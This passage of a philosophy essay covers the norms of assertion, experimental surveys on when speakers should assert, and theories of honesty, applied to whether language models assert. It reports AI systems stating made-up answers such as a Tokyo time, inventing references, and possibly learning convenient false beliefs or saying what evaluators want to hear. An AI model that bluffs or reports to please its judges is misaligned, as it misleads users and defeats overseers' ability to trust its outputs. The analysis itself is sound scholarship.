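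Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, changes the story so that Stella is not speaking as a teacher. She thinks it is irrational to base beliefs on faith and wishes she could stop doing so. She tells her own children that humans evolved from Homo erectus because she wants to tell them the truth. In another case, Bruno's depression makes him believe that his life will be full of frustration and sorrow. He knows the illness causes this belief. He considers his loving family and stable job, and tells his wife that he has a happy future. Neither of them is speaking for an employer or seems to be doing anything wrong.

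Milić suggests two accounts of what Stella is doing. The first is that she asserts something weaker, that *according to the best available evidence* humans evolved from Homo erectus. If a pupil challenges her, she need only show that the evidence supports this, and she could add that she prefers a different account. The second is that she performs a separate speech act, presenting, which brings different commitments. Tebben replies to the first suggestion by imagining that Stella's children object, "But Mom, you don't even believe that!" To answer them, she would have to cite the evidence and also say that evidence, not faith, shows what is true in such matters. She would then be defending the unqualified claim.

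Tebben himself argues that Stella *knows* what she tells the class. On his view, knowledge requires commitment to the truth of a claim, but not belief. Since people take on that commitment by asserting, Stella comes to know the claim by stating it. Similarly, when a general tells a private "You are now Lieutenant Smith", the statement becomes true, and the general comes to know it, as he says it. To show that knowledge doesn't require belief, Tebben appeals to eliminative materialism, the hypothesis that beliefs do not exist. If it were true, scientists could discover that it was, and they would then know it without believing it. An opponent can answer that if there are no beliefs, there may be no knowledge either. Another problem is that if people can know things without believing them, the knowledge norm no longer explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd.

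Lackey has to explain that absurdity too, since she holds that Stella may say that humans evolved from Homo erectus and may truthfully report that she doesn't believe it, yet may not say both in one sentence. Lackey answers that the combined sentence would mislead people, and that every theory needs a rule against misleading. She describes Nadia, who tells Hank that their friend Nina went to the bar after her tennis match. Nadia and Hank both know that Nina tends to go there only when she loses. Nadia knows that Nina won this time, but Hank will conclude from her true statement that Nina lost. Milić objects that Moore's sentences are not absurd solely because they mislead, since Nadia's remark misleads and isn't absurd. Rachel McKinnon suggests that Stella could answer a challenge by giving the evidence for the claim and her personal reasons for not believing it. Stella could say, "All the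 evidence shows that we evolved from Homo erectus, and we did, though my religion keeps me from believing it," which is strange but makes sense.

Turri has also questioned whether people would describe Stella as Lackey does. In Turri, *Selfless Assertions*, 150 Americans read a version of the story that did not say outright that she disbelieved what she told the class. 87 per cent agreed that she should say it, and 81 per cent agreed that "at least on some level" she believed it, knew it or recognised it (each group rated one of these verbs). He got similar results with another of Lackey's characters, a paediatrician who loses his conviction that vaccines are unconnected with autism after his own daughter's diagnosis, but still tells parents that there is no connection. When the question included "at least on some level", 89 per cent of 99 people credited the doctor with belief or knowledge,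 compared with 73 per cent of another 51 when it did not. Turri then told 50 people explicitly that the doctor did not believe what he told parents, and 80 per cent still said that on some level he did.

Tebben replies that these people rejected part of the story, so their answers don't show whether someone who really lacked the belief could properly assert the claim. That seems right, but the results do suggest that readers find such a person hard to imagine, and that some of the approval for Stella may come from readers thinking that deep down she agrees with what she says.

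As Lackey tells the story, Stella's statement seems acceptable because she follows the evidence. Her job explains why she is the one who speaks and why the children listen, but it would not be enough to make the statement acceptable. If a school board ordered a biologist to teach that the Earth is six thousand years old, she would have the same position and the same institution behind her, but it would still be wrong to tell the class so.

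### Spokespersons and groups

Institutions matter more when someone openly speaks for one. Tebben describes a copywriter who writes "this toothpaste will freshen your breath" for a television advertisement. The toothpaste company makes this assertion with the copywriter's help, and he asserts nothing himself. In Goffman's terms, he is the author and the company is the principal, so objecting that he doesn't believe the line would miss the point.

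In her later work on groups, Lackey argues that a group can assert something that no individual asserts, typically through an authorised spokesperson. The statement can even be one that no member of the group believes. Suppose a rail company has three managers vote on whether the track is clear, whether the signals work and whether a driver is available. The train runs only if all three answers are yes. Ann thinks the track is blocked, Ben thinks the signals are down, and Cara thinks there is no driver, but each of them answers yes to the other two questions. Every vote goes two to one in favour, so the company's spokesperson announces, "The last train will run tonight," although none of the managers believes it.

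This can still be a good procedure. If each manager is right about each question 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The majority is right about all three questions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a single manager. But these figures average over unanimous and divided votes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a two-to-one majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, so when all three votes are divided, the chance that all three answers are right is 51 per cent.

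A spokesperson who knows only the panel's record therefore has better grounds for the announcement than one who has seen tonight's votes, whose grounds are little better than a coin toss. Either spokesperson has the authority to speak for the company, so the announcement is the company's own. But that authority is not a reason to think the announcement is true, and a press secretary who knows that a line is false helps deceive people even if the assertion is someone else's.

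### Philosophers in the seminar room

In a seminar, a philosopher may assert that nobody has free will, or that numbers do not exist, while equally able colleagues who have read the same arguments disagree. She can hardly claim to know it, and if the disagreement troubles her, she may not fully believe it. Under the knowledge norm, much of what philosophers assert is therefore improper, perhaps including their assertions of the norm itself.

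Sanford Goldberg deals with this by letting the standard vary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably take to be common ground about their interests, the information they need and the quality of the information available. Knowledge may be the default, but less is enough in a seminar, where nobody expects conclusive evidence, and in some other settings a speaker may need more. This flexible rule fits many cases, but Goldberg has to explain why "How do you know?" and "I don't know" are appropriate in almost every setting.

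The philosopher has no reliable source for her claim, and her university does not vouch for what she says. Her flat statement is acceptable because her listeners expect to examine her reasons rather than take her word for it. She owes them a defence, as the commitment view says, and spends the next hour giving one. If she told a jury as an expert witness that nobody has free will, the jurors might well take her word for it, so she would need much better support for the same statement.

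### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers react differently to such cases, so some have asked other people about them. In Turri, *The test of truth*, Maria owns too many watches to remember and keeps an inventory that is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Turri asked 66 people whether Maria should tell her guest that she has one, after telling some of them that the inventory was right and others that it was wrong. Of those told that it was right, 3 per cent said that she should not, compared with over 80 per cent of those told that it was wrong.

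The stakes made little difference. In another experiment, with 105 people, the inventory was always wrong, and the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor. In these cases, 71, 65 and 74 per cent of participants, respectively, said that Maria should not claim to have the watch. Turri concludes that the rule for assertion requires at least truth.

Another experiment weakens that conclusion. Turri let 116 people choose among seven answers, from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was wrong, people most often chose to have Maria say what it indicated, qualified with "probably". But a surprising number wanted her to contradict it. She had no way of knowing that it was wrong, so these people can hardly have been judging what she was entitled to say. They seem to have been judging what would be best to say,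 given facts that only they had.

Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, describes a direct test of whether knowledge affects what people think someone should assert. In one story, an employee asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados have vitamin K. Some people read that she knows they do, and others that she doesn't know. Across a set of such stories, the odds that people would say the character should make the assertion were nearly 350 times higher when the character had knowledge. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 9 per cent to about 97 per cent. The effect was still extremely large when both versions said that Mallory believed the claim, or that she had evidence for it. This is good evidence that people care about more than belief, but weaker evidence against the justification norm, because a reader who learns that Mallory has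 evidence but does not know may infer that the evidence is poor.

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, got the opposite result for false claims. He recruited 1,091 people for two studies, each run in all three countries. In the first study, Bob has good grounds for thinking that a colleague, Jill, has an American car. In one version he is right, and in the other she has switched to a German one. Even when Bob was wrong, 80 per cent of Americans, 75 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Japanese thought that, if asked, he should say Jill has an American car.

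Kneer's second study varied the speaker's grounds. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he says gate 24. In one version he has found the flight on the departures list, and in the other he has failed to find it and has a hunch. The shares of participants who approved of his answer were as follows.

| Carlos's grounds | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
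| Departures list | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

Most participants agreed that Carlos believed what he said even when he had only a hunch, so they were not condemning him as a liar. Kneer concludes that the norm of assertion in these countries is justified belief, though he wants studies of small-scale societies before anyone calls it universal.

Turri could reply that people who approve of Bob are overlooking a breach because they don't blame him for it. In one of his experiments, Robert tells his dinner guests that there is a rare silver dollar in his library, unaware that a thief has just taken it. Only 46 per cent of participants said his statement was incorrect in any sense. Similarly, only 49 per cent said this about Doreen, the driver with the faulty speedometer, who had certainly broken a rule. But Turri's participants were less lenient with Maria, who was just as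 blameless, and this makes the reply less convincing.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, offer a better explanation of the conflict. They found that most people take a question about what a speaker "should say" to be about what is in the speaker's interest. Telling her guest something false is not in Maria's interest, even if she is entitled to say it. When they worded the question to prevent this reading, judgements overwhelmingly favoured rules that do not require truth. Kneer had compared "should have said" with "was appropriate to say" and found no difference, but only in the story about Carlos, where he varied the grounds for the claim and not its truth. So his comparison doesn't show that the wording makes no difference when a well-grounded claim is false. Wording can't be the whole explanation, however, since Kneer also asked what Bob "should" say and most people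 approved of the false claim.

Some evidence supports Turri. In *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), people rated an assertion for truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly, and its truth best predicted whether they thought a speaker should make it. But we would also expect this if they were thinking of how things would turn out for the speaker, because false statements tend to turn out badly. Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, reported experiments that favour a justified-belief rule. A reply, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, reports a failed attempt to replicate their results and finds that whether people consider an assertion *justified* itself depends heavily on whether it is true.

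On balance, the experiments support the view that an honest and careful speaker may properly say something that turns out to be false, though the matter isn't settled. They give much stronger evidence that a speaker with nothing to go on should not make an assertion. Almost nobody approved of Carlos when he answered from a hunch, and the bluffer on the platform doesn't even have a hunch.

### The rules applied to the platform

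The table assumes that the misled clerk had no sign that his timetable was old. It also assumes that the doubting clerk speaks for himself, and that he says "At 23:40" because the notice is good evidence.

| Rule or view | Clerk who has checked | Misled clerk | Liar | Bluffer | Doubting clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | Keeps it | Breaks it, with an excuse | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it, unless one can know without believing |
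| Truth norm | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it only by luck | Keeps it if the notice is right |
| Belief norm | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Justification norm | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, except on versions that also require belief |
| Lackey's rule | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Commitment view | Can defend his claim | Can show his timetable, but must withdraw once he hears of the change | Can defend his claim only with more lies | Cannot defend his claim | Can point to the notice |

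## What honesty asks of a speaker who does not know

Whether a speaker is honest depends on more than whether what he says is true. Few people would call the misled clerk dishonest, although he told the traveller something false. Most would call the bluffer dishonest if they knew how he had come up with his answer, even if it was true. The clerk also broke the knowledge norm honestly, so being honest is not the same as following that norm.

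### Sincerity, accuracy and truthfulness

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that people who depend on each other for information need two virtues, Sincerity and Accuracy. A sincere speaker says what she believes, and an accurate speaker takes care to get things right before she speaks, for example by checking a source or resisting wishful thinking. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026), Bernard Williams thought people could not cooperate without trust, and used this to explain why they came to value trustworthiness for its own sake.

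Even a speaker with both virtues may not be truthful, in the sense of saying only what is true. The misled clerk was sincere and careful but gave the wrong time, because the train had moved to 23:25. Sincerity, accuracy and truthfulness can each occur without the other two.

- The liar may well be accurate. To send the traveller wrong, he has to find out when the train really leaves, so he may study the timetable as carefully as an honest clerk would. What he then says is neither sincere nor true.
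- The bluffer says something true if the train happens to leave at 23:40, but he has taken no care and does not believe what he says.
- A careless version of the misled clerk has only sincerity. His timetable has last year's date on the cover in large figures, and he doesn't look.

When people call someone honest, they may be thinking only of sincerity or only of accuracy. Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *When liars are considered honest* that voters in liberal democracies care more about politicians' honesty than about whether they "deliver the goods". But if voters judge honesty by sincerity and not by accuracy, a politician who seems to mean what he says can spread falsehoods and still strike them as honest.

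### Why the bluffer is not a liar

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) considered "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit, which he distinguished from both lying and honest error. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises America's divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to give them false beliefs about history, but he doesn't care whether what he says is true.

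A liar can't be indifferent in this way, because he must think he knows the truth and shape his lie around it. The misled clerk is also guided by what he believes is true, but he is trying to report it. The bluffer says "23:40" because it sounds like something a helpful person would know, and he would have said the same if the train had left at 22:50.

Frankfurt also explained how the bluffer deceives even when he is right. He compared bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. The bluffer hides the fact that he isn't trying to report the truth about the train, even if he isn't hiding the truth itself.

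Frankfurt concluded that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because people who make claims without regard to the facts may lose the habit of attending to them. For a single hearer, the comparison is less clear. The bluffer's answer may be right, unlike the liar's, which is certain to be wrong. But if the traveller learned that the first man was lying, she could rule out 23:40. Learning that the second was bluffing would leave her knowing no more about the train than before she asked. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call the bluffer's attitude "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth.

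### Can a program be indifferent to the truth?

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They noted that Frankfurt usually defines bullshit as speech produced without concern for truth, but sometimes also requires that the speaker misrepresent his aims. Some of his examples don't meet the second condition. In one, a sick friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she wasn't trying to deceive him about that. The three philosophers therefore distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

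The philosophers argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they must come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. It may be right more often than chance, because true sentences often make text more convincing, but the same is true of a skilled human bullshitter. In both cases, they conclude, ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its output is true.

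The argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and training shaped it for that function much as selection shapes an organism. If having that function counts as having an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for something with beliefs and aims. The philosophers admit that this depends on controversial views about minds. They think the label matters either way, because the usual word for a model's false claims, "hallucination", suggests that its perception has failed. A language model perceives nothing, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

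One objection is that only something that could care about the truth can be indifferent to it. A stone doesn't care about the truth, but nobody calls it a bullshitter. The philosophers reply that stones don't produce text that looks like a series of claims. But a station departures board does. It has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and by the first half of their argument its display would be soft bullshit even if it were never wrong. They could answer that the rail company designed the board to show the right times. But then whether text is bullshit depends on how it is produced, and a lack of intentions doesn't show that it is.

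In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) judges a claim by how it was produced. It is bullshit if the impression it will make on the audience, rather than the evidence, determines its content. This does not require a mind, so DeVilling speaks of "bullshit without bullshitter". The departures board does not produce bullshit, because the movements of trains determine what it shows. Language models do, according to DeVilling, because developers train them on human ratings that reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth has no influence on their output.

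That last claim is too strong, because some of the training does reward correct answers. A model can be sensitive to the truth on questions that someone could check during training, such as sums, and much less so on others, such as tonight's train times from a small station. Indifference to truth comes in degrees, and the proposed "Bullshit Index" is an attempt to measure it. DeVilling's version of the charge is still better than the Glasgow philosophers', because evidence about how a particular model behaves could refute it.

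### Negligent falsehoods

If it is unclear what a program believes or cares about, one response is to judge it only by what it says, as *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes. The paper defines three properties that a system can have.

- It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.
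- It is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and its beliefs are true. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods, as the misled clerk did. Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for truthfulness, which outsiders can check without determining what the system believes.

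No speaker can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard is to avoid *negligent* ones. A statement breaks this standard if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system should have been able to recognise this. The judgement depends on what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and how much certainty the subject calls for, but not on why the system made the statement. Even a claim that is more likely true than false could break the standard if its wording suggested much more confidence than the claim deserved.

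This standard gives sensible results in the platform example. Suppose the model on the traveller's phone has no timetable and gives 23:40 a probability of six per cent. If that estimate is roughly right, an unqualified answer of "23:40" is about 94 per cent likely to be false, and the model breaks the standard by giving it, even if the train does leave then. So does a person who bluffs and happens to be right. A system that repeated a misprint from the official timetable would not be negligent, because it had no way of knowing about the error.

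Evans and colleagues also explain why they think requiring honesty is not enough. Responsibility can disappear inside an organisation, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied even though she has not, and a complex network of AI systems could work the same way. They also worry about what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for saying something false and for saying only what it believes, it can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. A sales system, for example, could come to believe that its product is the best. This could happen without anyone planning it, or a developer could do it on purpose.

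It is also hard to train a system to report its beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers reward answers they judge correct. They hope it will learn to report its best guess, but it could learn to say whatever they would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, both policies earn the same rewards. The two policies could give different answers later, for example if the wind gauge jams at zero and only the system has noticed. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct.

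Their result is also a problem for the truthfulness standard, since somebody has to judge which statements are likely to be false. A system that has learned to satisfy the judges will repeat their mistakes. Evans and colleagues recognize the related danger that governments or companies might take control of the judging and use it for propaganda or censorship.

### Honesty as keeping faith

A truthful answer can still be dishonest. In an example that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary went on a date with Valentino last night, but she answers only that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is sincere, accurate and true, yet she has plainly been dishonest with John.

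Nathan Robert Howard and N. G. Laskowski explain such cases by comparing dishonesty to cheating. The University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarizes their view of acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow." On their account, people who take part in an activity are entitled to trust each other to keep its unspoken rules. Someone acts honestly towards another person if she vindicates that trust by following the rules, and dishonestly if she violates it by culpably breaking them. This definition of dishonesty covers broken promises and marked cards as well as lies.

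*Honesty and Trust* (Stairs 2024) illustrates the idea with two conversations. Bob tells Alice that Carl will be out of town this weekend. Bob doesn't believe this, but he may want her company for himself. People can rely on assertions only if speakers normally believe them, so Bob has violated the trust his words entitled Alice to have. In the other conversation, a casual acquaintance asks Fran how she is, and she says "Fine" despite a migraine. Polite custom lets people say what they don't believe in such exchanges, so Fran betrays nobody. The account also explains why a poker player may bluff but the bystander on the platform may not. Poker players trust each other only to follow the rules of poker, which allow bluffing, whereas the traveller was asking for information.

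A weakness of the account is that it ties honesty to what people are entitled to expect. Stairs quotes Laskowski as saying that a politician who promises something he knows he won't do is "perhaps" not being dishonest, depending on the norms for campaign promises. By the same reasoning, if everyone came to expect chatbots to make up train times, a chatbot that did so might violate no one's trust, though it would seem more natural to say that people had got used to dishonesty.

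Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree that honesty depends on trust, but raise three other objections.

- Honesty can go beyond what anyone is entitled to. Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17 per cent of his new business partner's profits, when they had agreed on 16. Checking the contract for her is not his job, but he tells her anyway. He is being especially honest, though she had no right to expect it.
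- Dishonesty need not be culpable. Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is dishonest, but fully justified.
- People can be dishonest with themselves. Howard and Laskowski say that someone who cheats at solitaire has given herself permission, so she violates no trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that if permission came so easily, nobody could ever be dishonest with herself.

They therefore define an honest act as one that gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and a dishonest act as one that gives objective reasons for distrust. A reason is objective if a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would consider it when advising that person whether to trust the agent. It doesn't matter whether the other person becomes more trusting. Someone may lose her hearer's trust by honestly reporting a truth that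 is hard to believe. A con artist may win a victim's trust with small favours that are part of a plan to rob him, but an informed bystander would still advise the victim to keep away.

### What the listener has at stake

To apply this to speech, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which holds that speakers are expected to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. When people are exchanging information, this means following four maxims: say as much as is needed and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). A speaker can satisfy Quality and still be dishonest. Mary did, and so did Saint Athanasius in a story Bernard Williams tells. Persecutors rowing past on a river asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied, "Not far away."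 He was dishonest because he told them less than they needed, though this is easy to excuse, since he may have been trying to save his life. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that being honest in speech means cooperating fully, under all four maxims.

They add a fifth maxim, Consideration. A speaker should not say something if she has reason to believe that the listener would not rely on it, given her evidence and what he has at stake.

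Their main example is Norma, who forms her beliefs carefully and is usually right. She has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She knows some of her beliefs are bound to be wrong, but has no reason to suspect this one. Bob asks her whether it will rain because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in wet weather. Norma's belief is justified, and she could leave her own umbrella at home. But if she tells Bob flatly that it won't rain, she invites him to risk his safety on evidence he would consider too weak if he knew what it was.

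This can be so even when her evidence stays the same. Suppose that forecasts like Norma's are right 95 times in 100. Bob values a dry hike at 1, being caught on the mountain in the rain at −100, and staying at home at 0. If he relies on her, his average result is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so he should stay at home. Now suppose he is only deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, and values free hands at 1, a soaking at −5, and taking the umbrella at 0. If he relies on her, the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, so he should rely on her. Norma can honestly tell Bob "It won't rain" before the short walk, but not before the hike, at least without a qualification. Similarly, Jessica Brown's Sally had good enough grounds to board a train but not to assure a stranger that it was an express.

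The maxim depends on what the speaker has reason to think, not on how good her evidence is. An oracle tells Orelia, a Greek general, that her side will win tomorrow's battle, and she tells her king that they will win. If she knows that the king doesn't believe in oracles, she is not being fully honest. If she and the king both believe in them, she is honest, even though the oracle is worthless. She is still honest if the king has stopped believing in them since they last met and she doesn't know.

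### Speakers who are unaware of their own ignorance

The difficulty with the oracle case is that if Orelia is honest because she has no idea that her evidence is bad, a speaker can pass the test by being ignorant of her own ignorance. Another of the paper's examples shows this. Suze badly wants her friend Jeremy to be happy. He plays her some music he has written and asks whether it is ready for a producer. Without realising it, she attends only to its good points and concludes that it is great. Suze knows that she tends to flatter people without noticing, so she has reason to think that Jeremy would not rely on her opinion, and it would be less than honest to give it flatly. If she lacked that self-knowledge, she could give the same opinion without breaking the maxim, even though the music would be just as flawed and Jeremy would have just as much to lose.

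Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say that Norma would be at fault if she failed to think about Bob's risk. On their view, a speaker must consider what her listener has at stake, but doing so doesn't help her find a flaw in her evidence that she has no sign of.

The maxim also fits badly with their own definition of honesty, under which the fully informed bystander would treat an honest speaker's statement as evidence both that she is committed to finding out the truth and that she does so reliably. A bystander who knew that the oracle was worthless would hardly recommend Orelia as reliable. The definition could be limited to good faith. The king would then have reason to trust Orelia to tell him what she thinks is well founded, but no reason to trust her forecasts. This seems right about her, but it means that an honest speaker may be useless as a source.

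The same difficulty weakens their reply to Evans and colleagues, which is that an honest system would avoid negligent falsehoods because the maxim of Quality forbids claims without adequate evidence. If "adequate" means adequate in fact, Orelia breaks the maxim and is not fully honest after all. If it means adequate as far as the speaker can tell, the maxim allows a system to state falsehoods it should have recognised.

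To answer the worry about strategic delusion, they describe Cooper, a detective who wants to learn the secrets of a flat-earth society that screens new members with a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the Earth is flat, and he passes the test. He is honest when he says the Earth is flat, but his statement is part of a larger dishonest act that began when he planned to take the pill. A thoroughly honest agent would never have begun it. This answer covers an agent that sets out to delude itself, but Evans and colleagues also feared that training might instil convenient false beliefs without any such plan. A system trained that way would have done nothing comparable to taking the pill.

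The American philosopher Christian Miller has a simpler view, that dishonesty is intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. In the interview *Can We Be Honest* (Miller's Book Review, 2026), he accepts that someone who sincerely says the Earth is flat is being honest, though he distinguishes people who came by the belief innocently from those who deceived themselves into it. By this definition, Orelia is clearly honest, and so is Suze if she is unaware of her bias. The bluffer is still dishonest. He has no view about the train to distort, but he is aware that he doesn't know when it leaves, and he presents himself as someone who does.

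In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) rejects the idea that honesty concerns only the facts as the speaker sees them. That idea does leave hearers with little protection against sincere error, but this may be a reason to ask speakers for accuracy as well as honesty, not to broaden the definition of honesty to include accuracy. Suppose Suze gives Jeremy her opinion of his music, and the music fails. He will want to know whether she misled him or misjudged the music, because asking her to be frank would help only if she had misled him.

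Whether a speaker is honest also depends on their role. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that Lackey's creationist teacher is honest when she teaches evolution, because her pupils want to learn what the science supports, not what she believes. She would be dishonest if she said the same to a friend who asked for her own opinion. Language models have no settled role, since people consult them as research assistants, doctors, therapists and friends. A model may mistake which of these a user wants. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also doubt that "honest" applies to a system that it would be wrong to treat as a person.

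### Honest ways to speak without knowledge

A speaker who doesn't know can still be honest, and often helpful, by qualifying the claim, saying where it comes from or declining to make it.

Qualifying a claim matters even for a speaker who judges her own uncertainty perfectly. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its results. But if it states every answer flatly, a user who believes them all will be wrong 15 times, with no warning. DeVilling suggests that a model should state answers plainly above 90 per cent confidence, qualify them between 60 and 80, and put its doubts first below 60. Fixed limits like these would still not suit Bob, because a plain statement at 95 per cent confidence is not good enough for his hike. A speaker who says "perhaps" before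 everything is no more informative than one who never says it, since hearers can't tell her good answers from her guesses.

Naming the source helps even when the speaker doesn't know how good the source is. If Orelia had said "The oracle says that we will win", the king could have applied his own opinion of oracles, including doubts she hadn't heard about. If the misled clerk had said "The timetable I have here gives 23:40", the traveller might have asked how old it was. Naming the source is the best available remedy when a speaker doesn't know that she is ignorant. It works only if she used the source and doesn't hide any faults she knows it has. A language model that invents a reference to support an invented claim makes the bluff harder to detect.

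A speaker can always decline to answer, and Evans and colleagues want their standard to let AI systems do so in almost every case. They also point out that a system that never said anything would be perfectly honest and truthful, so developers must aim for useful answers as well. "I don't know" can itself be dishonest. If a clerk has mislaid tonight's timetable but knows that the last train nearly always leaves between 23:20 and 23:45, he would leave out something the traveller needs by saying only that he doesn't know.

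DeVilling reports that in October 2024 a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 p.m. When the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said it had no access to real-time data, which it could have said the first time. Similarly, the model on the traveller's phone could say that it doesn't have tonight's timetable, that last trains often leave late in the evening, and that she should check the departures board before she goes for a drink.

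## Whether language models assert anything

A model that answers "At 23:40" without a timetable breaks the rule against negligent falsehoods proposed by Evans and colleagues. But that rule concerns what a system states, and some philosophers deny that a language model states anything. They doubt that anything on the traveller's phone has presented the time as true and vouched for it, as a clerk would, though they accept that she can learn from the words on her screen, as she can from a thermometer.

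### The case that chatbots assert

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) examine what they call the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which holds that chatbots can make assertions and that some of their current output already counts as assertion. They do not accept the thesis in full, but they give three reasons for taking it seriously.

One argument that language models make assertions starts from what their output is for. If developers train a model only to predict text, its sentences may have no function except to be probable. But developers usually go on to train it to give correct answers, and people keep using it because enough of the answers are informative, so informing people becomes part of the output's function. This fits theories that say assertion aims at truth, or that its function is to give hearers true beliefs.

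Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes. If the traveller asks for a short story about a missed train and the model outputs "The last train left at 23:40", she won't complain when she learns that the real one left at 23:25, but she would if the same sentence had answered her question. People who worry about "hallucinations" therefore assume that a model presents only some of its output as fact. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on Moore's paradox in language models, distinguishes assertion from reading aloud, which requires a speaker to say what is printed, whatever she knows about it. So if a model is given both an old notice and tonight's timetable, it should output the old time when asked to read out the notice and the new time when asked when the train leaves. A model that reliably did both would be treating reciting and stating differently, as speakers do.

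The third reason concerns how speakers behave after making a claim. We expect people to defend and explain what they assert, to avoid contradicting it a moment later, and to take it back if someone shows it is unsupported. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots do all this impressively, though imperfectly, and far better than clocks or recorded messages.

Taking a claim back is the hardest of these to judge. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), which says that language models may assert falsehoods, cites John MacFarlane's rule that a speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from the speaker's present context. Suppose the traveller asks "Are you sure?" and the model withdraws "23:40". The withdrawal is good evidence of retraction only if the model would have stood by a well-supported answer. It also normally affects only that traveller's conversation, so the next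 traveller to ask may get "23:40" again. If a clerk took back the time and then repeated it to the next person in the queue, we would say he hadn't really taken it back.

### Understanding, intentions and the hearer's mind

One objection is that nobody can assert a sentence without understanding it, and that chatbots do not understand theirs. Objectors usually defend the second claim by noting that chatbots learned from text, and ask how a system without a body could understand "red" or "sad". Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people partly understand "red", and many leading models now process images and sound as well as text. Understanding "addition" or "gene" is largely a matter of knowing what follows from what, which a system might learn from text. Similarly, part of understanding "The last train leaves at 23:40" is knowing that nobody can catch it at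 midnight. Researchers can test whether a model draws such inferences consistently.

Another objection is that chatbots can't assert anything because they have neither beliefs nor intentions. On this view, a speaker must intend to say what she asserts and must be able to believe or disbelieve it. She needn't believe it, because liars assert what they don't believe. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, for example, they would not be asserting it.

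Williams and Bayne answer that beliefs and intentions may be partial too, and that researchers have found states in models that work somewhat like beliefs. They cite experiments by Todd and colleagues as evidence of something like intentions. Todd and colleagues found compact internal patterns for tasks such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite, and they could start or interrupt a task across a wide range of texts by changing its pattern. Intentions also guide behaviour in this way. But these patterns are evidence for only part of what the objection requires, because someone testing a microphone may intend to name the capital of Chad without intending to tell anyone what it is.

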